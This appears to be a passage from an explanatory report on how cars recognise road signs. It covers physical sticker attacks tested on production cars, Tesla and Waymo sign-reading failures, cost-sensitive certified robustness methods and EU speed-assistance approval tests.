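The researchers chose RP2, SIB and FTE, three attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests. This version of RP2 targets detectors and comes from the same group as the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. All three use stickers to hide a sign, so the tests don't show how easily an attacker could make these cars read one sign as another.

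An attacker normally can't inspect a carmaker's software. The team therefore designed each sticker pattern against an open detector, either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars. They had to rebuild the three attacks because the original code was not public.

The researchers drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a sunny rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres away. Without stickers, the cars displayed the right sign in all 15 runs. The table gives the results with stickers, from three runs for each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and open detector.

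| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Result against the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | Hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when designed on Faster R-CNN; otherwise failed |
| SIB | 46.1% | Hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when designed on YOLO v5; otherwise failed |
| FTE | 89.8% | Failed in every run |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work on a given car. FTE had the best published result, and its designers had reported success against an unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars in this test. RP2 had the worst published result, but the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid C2's stop sign in all three runs.

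Three runs are too few to rule out an attack, because one that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The low speed also gave each car about 22 seconds to find the sign from 50 metres away. At 50 km/h it would have less than four seconds, so hiding a sign might be easier in normal traffic.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That looks too high, because the figure includes all sales by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

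### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars remembered a sign they had detected until they had driven past its position, which may explain many of the failures.

To test this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present after a minute, but C1 did not. Ordinary tracking typically drops an object less than three seconds after it disappears, so the three cars must have stored the sign's position as well as its type.

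This memory suits how drivers use signs. A stop sign matters until the car reaches it, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. The three cars that recognised speed limits displayed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, no matter how early they had detected it.

A car that remembers signs needs to detect one only briefly during its approach, so memory makes real signs harder to hide and phantom signs easier to create. This is consistent with the results of Ma and colleagues, whose posters made two production cars display false signs, though they did not test for memory.

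Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too, because memory can't explain all the results. Every attack on C1 failed even though it had no memory, while C2, the only car that the attacks fooled, did have it.

The effect on confusions is less clear. To turn a remembered 30 into 80, an attacker may have to suppress every correct reading as well as produce a wrong one. This depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which the experiment did not test. If the first reading stays, an error made at long range, when the sign is only a few pixels wide, could persist despite many correct readings at closer range.

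### Counting success once per sign

Most earlier studies averaged an attack's success over video frames. Wang and colleagues instead judge success once for each sign that the driver or car has to react to. An attack meant to hide a stop sign succeeds only if the system fails to display the sign before the car passes it. For a speed-limit sign, they check whether the limit appears as the car passes.

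Two attacks can have the same success rate per frame but opposite results per sign. Suppose each attack works in half the frames as a car approaches, and the car remembers any sign it detects. An attack that hides a real sign fails, because the other half of the frames are more than enough for the car to detect it. An attack that creates a phantom sign succeeds, because it only needs to work in one frame. Both attacks average 50% per frame, but success per sign is 0% for the hiding attack and 100% for the phantom.

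A simplified calculation shows how fast the gap grows. Let p be the chance that an attack works at any one moment when the car could store a sign, and n the number of such moments. If the moments are independent,

chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a phantom = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the attacker hides a sign about 3% of the time and creates a phantom about 97% of the time. The gap is narrower in practice because real frames are not independent: glare or an awkward angle affects many in a row. Wang and colleagues' own model also gives gaps of more than 90 percentage points in some cases.

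Under the new measures, the scores of some earlier attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attackers had full access to the model. One design feature that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added about 1. Frame averages can therefore exaggerate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of phantom ones.

### A Tesla in Brussels

Cars also misread signs without an attacker. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) from 20 to 22 July 2026. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

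The group drove about 400 km in one new Model 3. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives the most detailed account of the results. The main part of the test covered 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. The car drove some of them several times, for 59 passes in all.

The car exceeded the 30 km/h limit on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. Its top speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h. This figure is an average of peak speeds and leaves out the 13 stretches where the car kept to the limit, but several news reports give it as the car's average speed.

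In many cases, the car read the 30 sign correctly and briefly showed it on the screen, but then displayed 50 as the limit in force and chose its speed accordingly. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the stretches, or roughly 26 of them. On at least ten of those, the car still stayed within 30, perhaps because traffic held it back or the planner slowed it for other reasons.

The reason 50 replaced 30 is unknown. The system combines camera readings with map data, according to Just Auto, so an outdated map could be responsible. Or the software may have dropped the limit too soon. A zone limit continues past junctions until a sign ends it, but software that treated it as an ordinary limit could discard it at the first side street.

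The driver's settings don't explain the speeding. The testers had set Speed Offset, which lets the car exceed the limit by a chosen percentage, to zero. They had also turned off Contextual Max Speed, another European setting that affects the car's speed.

Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites the World Health Organization for a pedestrian's risk of death being nearly six times as high at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a ratio of about 5.4, with the risk rising from 0.8% to 4.2%. Both figures assume that the car doesn't brake before hitting the pedestrian.

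The group also found that the car went too fast at 5 of 12 places in residential zones with a 20 km/h limit. On six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, it never displayed the correct limit of 30 km/h. It tried to overtake several times, and the driver had to stop some of these attempts. However, the group reported that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them.

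An advocacy group chose the streets and the questions, which is a reason to be cautious about the percentages. But the Flemish transport administration had reported similar problems. In June it warned the minister that the software had repeated problems with road signs and lane markings during tests, according to The Brussels Times' *Self-driving Teslas approved for Flemish roads despite safety concerns*. In several cases, these problems led to a traffic violation or forced the driver to intervene.

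### The replies and later decisions

Tesla did not comment on the Belgian test when Reuters asked, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). In its own study that September, the company had said that cars using the system match the surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved the system in Europe, replied that it would consider the report in its monitoring. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called the software "a learning system" and stressed that the driver "remains 100% responsible". That answers who is legally responsible, but the display showed the driver the wrong limit on most of the stretches.

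On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers in Europe could previously let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the new maximum is 10%. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* describes the cap as a compromise with Germany, one of several countries with concerns about the system. Sweden's transport administration had wanted Tesla to remove the option altogether.

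The cap restricts deliberate speeding but doesn't correct a wrong speed limit. If the software uses a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, a cap of 10% over the limit still allows 55.

The European Union had planned to consider approval for all member states on 6 October, but no vote took place. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. By then, Tesla had renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

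### Waymo and the closed ramps

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to notice a missed sign. In June 2026, the company recalled the software in 3,871 of them because they could enter closed motorway work zones and keep driving at speed.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into a planned work zone. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that on 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

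A car that misses a ramp closure sign drives on, and an ordinary map reinforces the mistake by showing the ramp as open. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so up-to-date closure data could in principle have warned the cars even when they missed the signs.

In the filing, Waymo gives two possible causes of the events. The software could fail to recognise a work zone, or it could wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards. Better sign recognition might not have helped in the second case.

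Waymo stopped all motorway driving on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events. On 16 June, it began updating its software to avoid closed work zones and to detect when a car was already in one.

### Recognition errors and errors in using a reading

A car's speed alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. With the old 50% margin, a Tesla that had correctly stored a limit of 30 could drive at 45, close to the 44 measured in Brussels. Only the displayed limit and the recorded settings distinguish the two cases.

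| Case | What the system recognised | What the car did | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2020 | 85 instead of 35 mph | Began to accelerate | Recognition |
| Brussels 30 zones | Often 30, the correct limit | Displayed 50 and often drove too fast | After recognition |
| Tesla with a speed margin | The correct limit | Exceeded it by the chosen percentage | No misreading; a permitted setting |
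| Waymo in Phoenix | No ramp closure | Drove into work zones | Recognition, according to the filing |
| Waymo in the Bay Area | Unclear | Drove between cones | Recognition, priorities or both |

An earlier Waymo recall may also involve an error that came after recognition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The slowing suggests that the car had detected the bus.

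The distinction affects which repairs would work. Training a classifier not to confuse 30 with 50 would do little for a car that reads 30 correctly and then replaces it with another value. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this error, because the classifier read the sign correctly.

### Why these cases don't give error rates

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times the error could have happened. For Waymo, this means counting all the closed ramps and work zones its cars met, including those they avoided. The company reports more than 170 million miles of autonomous driving, according to Libertatea's *Waymo cheamă în service 4.000 de robotaxi-uri din cauza problemelor pe autostradă*, but this covers all kinds of road, and its motorway service began only in November 2025. Dividing the thirteen events by that distance would be a very poor measure of how often the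 cars miss a closure.

The events may not be independent either. Every car in the fleet runs similar software, so several can misread the same work zone in one night.

The Belgian test's count, 16 stretches out of 29, comes from one car with one software version in one region. Even if the group had picked the stretches at random from Brussels' 30 km/h zones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The group chose the stretches to examine low-speed streets, so the result can't be applied to Tesla's driving in general. Repeated passes add less information than new streets, because the same software may make the same mistake on the same street every time.

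Two figures from large sets of driving data have a different weakness, because neither measures how often the cars had the wrong speed limit. A car that drives at 44 in a 30 zone and hits nobody does not add to a count of collisions. Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with the system on than with manual driving, based on more than 100 million km in five European countries. Tesla acknowledges on its *Article 39* dashboard that drivers choose when to use the system, which could make the comparison uneven. The Dutch authorities reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents".

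## Can a classifier be trained or certified against the costly confusions?

Researchers have trained classifiers that resist chosen confusions much better than classifiers given general robustness training. For many images, they can also prove that no tiny change by an attacker can cause a chosen confusion. Their classifiers sort handwritten digits, everyday photographs and skin lesions, so the results are only indirect evidence about road signs.

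### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

The simplest remedy keeps the model and changes how the system picks its answer. A classifier normally reports the most probable class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends the class with the lowest expected cost instead:

expected cost of answering j = Σ P(i) × cᵢⱼ, summed over the possible true classes i,

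where P(i) is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for this image, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of reading i as j.

Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.90 for "80", 0.08 for "30" and 0.02 for "stop". The table uses the costs from the small cost matrix above, such as 8 for reading a 30 sign as 80 and 0.2 for reading an 80 sign as 30.

| Answer | Cost if the sign is stop | Cost if it is 30 | Cost if it is 80 | Expected cost |
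|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.08 × 0.1 | 0.90 × 2 | 1.81 |
| 30 km/h | 0.02 × 2 | 0 | 0.90 × 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 80 km/h | 0.02 × 10 | 0.08 × 8 | 0 | 0.84 |

The car should report 30, even though that sign has a probability of only 8%. With these penalties, 80 is the best answer only if its probability is above about 97.6%. The choice is sensitive to the penalties, and the 0.2 for reading 80 as 30 was partly a guess. If it were 2, the best answer here would be 80.

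This rule allows the costs to change with the road, for instance when the map shows a motorway, without retraining. But it needs accurate probabilities. SLDS LMU, a data science group in Munich, states this condition in its lecture slides.

An attacker who can alter the image can also alter the probabilities. To make the car read a 30 sign as 80, the attacker has to raise the probability of "80" above 97.6% instead of just above the others. That is harder but may still be possible, since one attack by Pavlitska and colleagues reached 95% confidence in the wrong sign. The rule also makes the opposite attack easier, because on a motorway the attacker only has to lower the probability of a genuine 80 sign to 97% to make the car report a lower limit.

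### Certified robustness as a guaranteed margin

A certificate avoids this problem by covering every change the attacker could make within a stated limit. It uses the margin, the classifier's score for the true sign minus its score for a particular wrong sign. As long as the margin between "stop" and "80" stays positive, the classifier cannot label the stop sign as 80.

Computing the exact smallest margin that an attacker could produce usually takes too long, so Zhang and Evans use Wong and Kolter's method to compute a lower bound. The difficulty comes from the network's many units, each of which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative input into zero. The method instead allows each unit a range of outputs, which forms a triangle when plotted against the input. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, for example, an input of 1 should give exactly 1, but the method allows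 anything from 1 to 1.5.

The looser problem is much easier to solve. It includes everything the real network can do and more, so its smallest margin is never higher than the real network's. If that margin is positive, the guarantee holds.

Suppose the lower bounds for a stop sign are 1.2 against "80" and −0.4 against "no entry". No allowed change can then make the classifier output "80". The negative bound can mean either that an allowed change can make it output "no entry" or that the bound is too loose to rule this out. Ordinary certified robustness requires a positive bound against all 42 wrong GTSRB signs, so it would count this image as a failure.

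### Training with a cost matrix

Zhang and Evans count only the failures that matter. They begin with a cost matrix and call a confusion costly if its entry is above zero. If each entry is either 1 or 0, they measure

cost-sensitive robust error = 1 − (images with a guarantee against every costly confusion) / (images whose class has at least one costly confusion).

When confusions have different costs, robustness can be measured by the robust cost. This adds up the costs of all the confusions that cannot be ruled out for an image, then averages these totals over the images whose class has a costly confusion. If a stop sign could be read as 30 (cost 2) or as 80 (cost 10) and neither can be ruled out, that image's total is 12. But a car can read the sign as only one limit at a time, so the worst outcome costs 10. The robust cost can therefore exceed the harm an attacker could do.

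Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = average error on unaltered images + α × Σ [class average of log(1 + Σ cᵢⱼ × e^(−Jᵢⱼ))].

The outer sum runs over the true classes i that have at least one wrong answer with a nonzero cost, and the inner sum runs over those wrong answers j. Jᵢⱼ is the lower bound on the margin, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. With a cost of 10, a single confusion adds about 5.3 to the penalty if its bound is −3 and 0.4 if its bound is 3.

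The second term averages within each class before adding the classes together, so a rare stop sign has as much influence as a common speed limit sign. Because the cost is inside the logarithm, multiplying it by ten has the same effect as lowering the bound by 2.3, rather than making the penalty ten times as large. Training therefore requires a wider margin for costlier confusions.

Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared it with a model trained to resist every confusion equally. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 20% of its range on the digits and up to 2/255 on the photographs. The table shows the share of images for which they could not guarantee resistance to the listed confusions.

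| Data | Confusions to prevent | Trained against all confusions equally | Trained against the listed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | Any even digit read as any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
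| CIFAR-10 | Any vehicle read as an animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The gains were generally largest when the list of costly confusions was short. Ordinary accuracy hardly suffered. The error rate on unaltered digits was 3.39% for the comparison model and between 2.49% and 3.52% for the others. On the photographs, it was 31.80% for the comparison model and between 24.80% and 31.55% for the others, which is still far too high for use in a car.

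Training also reduced the robust cost when some errors were assigned higher costs than others. In one test, modelled on a forger raising the amount on a cheque, misreading a digit as a larger one had a cost equal to the square of the difference, and other errors had no cost. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. In another test, misreading a vehicle as an animal had ten times the cost of confusing two vehicles, and the robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095.

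Zhang and Evans call both datasets toys with no obvious real-world costs, and they chose costs to represent different kinds of task. Their results show that a classifier can be trained to fit a given cost matrix. Whether such training would reduce harm on the road depends on how well the matrix describes that harm.

Another experiment tested whether cost-sensitive training without robustness would be enough. The table uses the forger's costs again, with a small cost of 0.1 for misreading a digit as a smaller one.

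| Training | Error rate, unaltered digits | Average cost, unaltered digits | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-sensitive only | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, all confusions equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust and cost-sensitive | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Cost-sensitive training alone reduced the cost of ordinary errors by 70% but left the robust cost at 85.197, the highest value possible with this matrix. Zhang and Evans therefore could not rule out any costly confusion for any image. The experiment did not test Elkan's rule, but that rule also depends on scores that an attacker can change. General robustness training made ordinary errors almost five times as costly. The combined method avoided most of that increase.

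### Certifying with random noise

The method of Zhang and Evans works only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use a technique that also works for large ones. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the class with the most votes. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares can change only slowly. This allows a guarantee up to a certain size of change, called the certified radius:

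radius = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the vote share of the true class, and q is the vote share of a wrong class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The radius is measured in the L2 norm.

In the standard method, q belongs to the strongest wrong class. Xin and colleagues use the strongest *costly* wrong class instead. Suppose the model classifies 70% of the noisy copies of an 80 sign as "80", 25% as "60" and 1% as "30", with σ = 0.5. The standard radius depends on the 25% for "60" and is about 0.30. If only "30" is costly, the radius depends on the 1% and is about 0.71. The model and the votes are the same, but the second radius is larger because it guarantees only that the sign will not be read as 30.

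If the strongest wrong class is costly, the two radii are equal. In practice, the system has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds at a stated confidence level.

Xin and colleagues also train models to have larger radii for the costly confusions. The next table compares their training method with the best of four general robustness methods in each case. All guarantees are for a radius of 0.5. Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and HAM10k is a set of skin photographs.

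| Data | Costly confusions | Images with a guarantee, best general method | Images with a guarantee, cost-sensitive method | Overall accuracy, general → cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cat read as dog | 58.0% | 92.4% | 65.7% → 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat read as anything else | 27.3% | 54.8% | 65.9% → 67.5% |
| Imagenette | Petrol pump read as anything else | 64.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% → 79.6% |
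| HAM10k | Malignant read as benign (cost 10) or the reverse (cost 1) | 21.1% | 34.4% | 82.7% → 83.2% |
| ImageNet | Street sign read as anything else | 70.0% | 84.0% | 57.1% → 53.4% |
| ImageNet | Traffic light read as anything else | 67.0% | 76.0% | 57.1% → 53.6% |

The two ImageNet classes are the closest to driving, but they test whether a model can tell a street sign from other objects, not whether it can tell one sign from another. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the gain of 14 percentage points for street signs is about seven images. On HAM10k, the improved model still found only 41.3% of the malignant lesions.

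Simply giving more weight to images from the sensitive classes accounts for part of the gains. Xin and colleagues also modified three of the general methods in this way. The best of these reached 53.5% for cats read as anything else, close to the full method's 54.8%, and 78% on traffic lights, slightly better than the full method. The full method was clearly better on the single confusion of cat with dog, where the best reweighted model reached 80.4%.

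In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, with a smaller radius of 0.25, the method of Zhang and Evans gave guarantees against one costly confusion for 92.4% of the images, and the newer method did so for 93.5%. The newer method's overall accuracy was much higher, at 80.9% compared with 61.2%.

### Protecting one class

Some defences, such as the group-based defence of Lin and colleagues, train against attacks without giving a guarantee. Another, from *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), protects a single class. It assigns a cost of 10 to every confusion into or out of that class and 1 to every other confusion, then adds the expected cost to the usual loss during adversarial training.

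On handwritten digits, a model trained adversarially with unequal costs to protect the digit 4 classified 4s with 74% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 27% for an ordinary model. Much of that gain may come from adversarial training. Shen and colleagues say that the costs add protection, but their results tables include no model trained adversarially with equal costs.

The defence also failed against stronger attacks and on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the CW attack reduced accuracy on the protected class to zero, whichever class was protected. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy on the three protected classes reported was below 5% under every attack.

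This matrix would also be a poor fit for road signs because it treats both directions of a confusion alike.

### Redesigning the signs

Road authorities could also make the signs themselves harder to confuse. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) kept each sign's outer shape but redrew and recoloured the picture inside it. They used seven signs: no trucks, no overtaking, no overtaking by trucks, and warnings of slippery roads, roadworks, children and cyclists.

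They chose the pictures first. For each sign in turn, they collected five alternatives to the original, trained models on each version and kept the picture that gave the highest accuracy under attack. They then adjusted the colours step by step. At each step, they trained the model a little further, attacked it, and shifted one sign's colour in the direction that reduced the model's errors on the attacked images.

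The researchers generated 22,050 synthetic sign images for these tests. They made one set of designs to resist small changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel, and another to resist stickers that cover about 5% of the image. The table gives the results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

| Attack | Signs | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | Original | 87.84% | 49.25% |
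| Small changes to every pixel | Redesigned | 93.47% | 74.43% |
| Simulated stickers | Original | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| Simulated stickers | Redesigned | 97.11% | 83.86% |

Colour contributed more than the choice of picture. The gains also held for a second network under both attacks, and for a third under small pixel changes, the only attack the team tested on it.

Shua and colleagues then tested whether people could still read the signs. They analysed the answers of 108 online participants, who saw a legend and then matched 14 images to the seven meanings. Average accuracy was 94% for the original signs, 90% for those designed to resist pixel changes and 93% for those designed to resist stickers. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant. But drivers who meet an unfamiliar sign at speed have a harder task than people at a screen who have just studied a legend.

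The attacks were untargeted, so the gains don't show which confusions became rarer. The set also has no stop sign or speed limits. A speed limit would be harder to redesign because the number has to stay, but colour could still help by making a 30 look less like an 80.

The improvement comes with no guarantee, either. The researchers ran a verification program on images that had survived the pixel attacks. It found no successful attack, but it could not certify any of the images within ten minutes each. The researchers say the approach is not ready for real roads. Existing cars would also have to learn the new designs, as Volvo's did when Sweden redrew its children sign.

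### What a protected model gives up

A model can protect one class by predicting it too often. When Xin and colleagues protected cats in CIFAR-10, the error rate on unaltered cat images fell from 40.1% to 11.1%. But the share of dogs misclassified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and the error rate on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. Overall accuracy improved slightly, so the added errors on dogs did not show up in the average.

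They consider this acceptable because their cost matrix assigned zero cost to misreading a dog. For road signs, the equivalent would be a model that protects the 30 sign by reading many 80 signs as 30, which is dangerous on a busy motorway. A small cost for that confusion would discourage it, so a carmaker should assign zero cost only to confusions it can accept at a much higher rate.

Stronger protection also lowers accuracy more. As Xin and colleagues raised the weight on robustness, the share of cat images with a guarantee rose from 51% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 67% to 58%.

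A guarantee covers only the confusions on the list. In the example with the noisy copies, the certificate rules out reading the 80 sign as 30 up to a radius of 0.71, but it rules out 60 only up to 0.30. That is a sensible trade if reading the sign as 60 is harmless. An incomplete list is dangerous, and so is one that suits only one kind of road, because training builds a single set of costs into the model. Elkan's rule can switch to another cost matrix when the car leaves the motorway, whereas a trained model would need to be retrained or swapped for a second model.

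The guarantees also cover only very small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2 of the 255 steps if every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes equally. Turning a single white pixel black changes three values by 1 each, a combined change of √3, or about 1.7, which is more than three times the certified radius. A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels at once, so the black tape that made a Tesla read 35 as 85 would be far outside any guarantee described here.

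## How do official tests score speed-limit recognition?

European tests score speed-limit recognition by distance driven or by changes of speed limit. Distance-based accuracy is the share of the distance driven over which the system held the correct limit. Event-based accuracy is the share of speed-limit changes after which it showed the correct limit. Neither measure gives extra weight to the most harmful errors, such as reading 30 as 80.

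### Intelligent speed assistance in the EU

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can take the speed limit from signs, maps or both. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements a system must meet and the tests it must pass before a carmaker can sell it in the EU. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that the EU has required ISA in every new car since 2024. The British transport department says the law covers Northern Ireland but not Great Britain, according to Highways News' *ISA*.

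Every ISA system must display the limit and either warn the driver or restrain the car. If the carmaker chooses an audible warning, it must start after six seconds when the car is slightly over the limit and after three seconds when it is 30% over, and it can last no more than five seconds. A system that restrains the car must let the driver override it. Drivers can switch ISA off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

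The European Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort" system and leaves the driver responsible for the car's speed. If the system cannot determine a limit, it must notify the driver and display any assumed limit with a question mark. This requirement probably explains the question mark in European Teslas.

### Tests of single signs

The EU rule includes two tests of how a car responds to individual signs. In the first, a technical service (a testing body that works with the approval authority) chooses at least three different numerical speed-limit signs, including an electronic one. The signs must be in places that the car's map does not list, because the test is meant to show that the system can recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

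A driver then passes each sign faster than the limit it shows. The car must display every limit correctly within two seconds of passing the sign, or within 10 metres at speeds below 20 km/h. In two seconds, a car covers about 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h.

The second test uses at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it, such as one that ends an earlier restriction. For the other signs in the EU's catalogue, the carmaker can submit documents instead of testing them on the road or track.

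The signs must be undamaged, uncovered, correctly placed and in unobstructed view for at least one second. The requirements do not apply in blinding sunlight or in weather that makes signs hard to see, such as fog, heavy rain or snow. The tests therefore leave out many natural disturbances that cause misreadings, as well as attacks that visibly alter a sign, such as the strip of tape that made a Tesla read 35 as 85, which would probably count as vandalism.

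The rule also covers only speed limits, so a car loses nothing for failing to recognise a stop sign.

### The 400 km test drive

The third test is a drive of 400 km on public roads in the EU. Urban roads, non-urban roads and fast roads (motorways, expressways and dual carriageways) must each make up at least a quarter of the route. At least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

distance-based accuracy = distance with the correct limit / total distance × 100%.

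To pass, a car must score at least 90% over the whole drive and at least 80% on each of the three road types. The total excludes stretches where the rule does not require the system to determine the limit.

The carmaker, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand and are not supposed to choose one so extreme that it decides the result. They can stop after 300 km if the score has settled. The technical service can accept the carmaker's own data for parts of the test.

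A car can use its map as well as its camera during the drive, so a good score does not show that it reads signs well. The tests with unmapped signs guard against reliance on the map, but they may involve only three numerical signs.

### How a car can pass with many errors

Suppose a car covers 400 km, including 100 km in town, and meets 200 speed-limit changes. It misreads 60 of them, all in town, and each error lasts 0.3 km, so the car has the wrong limit for 60 × 0.3 = 18 km.

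| Measure | Calculation | Result | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, whole drive | (400 − 18) / 400 | 95.5% | 90% |
| Distance, urban roads | (100 − 18) / 100 | 82% | 80% |
| Changes of limit | (200 − 60) / 200 | 70% | None |

The car passes the test drive despite getting three in ten speed-limit changes wrong. Long stretches at a constant limit raise its distance score, because the system only has to keep displaying the same number.

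The errors could also all occur on the streets where speeding is most dangerous. If 30 km/h zones make up 15 km of the urban distance, a car that shows the wrong limit throughout those zones but nowhere else scores 85% in town and 96.25% overall. A test with a single 30 sign might expose a car that cannot read the sign, but not necessarily one that reads 30 correctly and then replaces it with 50, as the Tesla in Brussels often did.

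Measuring by distance also gives slow streets less weight than measuring by time would. A kilometre takes two minutes at 30 km/h and about 28 seconds at 130 km/h, but it counts the same at either speed.

### Thatcham's tests of three cars

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, compared the two measures on real cars in 2026. Its team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 on a variety of roads, for a total of just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km). Auto Express gives these results:

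| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Changes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 9.7% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's 90% minimum for total distance. The published scores don't separate road types, so they don't show whether each car also reached 80% in town. They also don't show that any car would fail EU approval, because the official test drive must take place in the EU.

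The MG's event score means that it was wrong at about a quarter of the speed-limit changes, not a quarter of the time, as some of the coverage suggests. It showed the wrong limit over only 8.7% of the distance. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds in its scoring.

All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out such readings. That would easily prevent some errors, but it would not stop a car from reading 30 mph as 60, because both are real British limits.

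Al-Ani also told Auto Express how far the cars' errors were from the true limit. When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, whereas the BMW's errors were much larger. Although the BMW had the best scores on both measures, its individual mistakes may have been more dangerous. It got 9.7% of the changes wrong and the Tesla 17.4%, so the BMW's errors would do more total harm if they were on average more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the Tesla's. The published figures are not enough to determine this, because they do not show how often each car's errors were too high or too low, or on which roads they occurred.

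Al-Ani suggests a minimum event-based accuracy of 90%, which only the BMW reached. Thatcham wants regulators to add an event-based test, arguing that drivers who see frequent errors will switch ISA off. The tests support the claim that a car can score well by distance despite many wrong changes, but they did not measure how many drivers switch the system off because of these errors.

Thatcham Research runs the Association of British Insurers' group rating system, which helps insurers set prices, and it plans to use its ISA results in a new vehicle risk rating. It is also a member of Euro NCAP, which has adopted its own event-based measure. These ties are a reason to want independent confirmation of the results, though they give Thatcham no obvious motive to favour one of the three cars.

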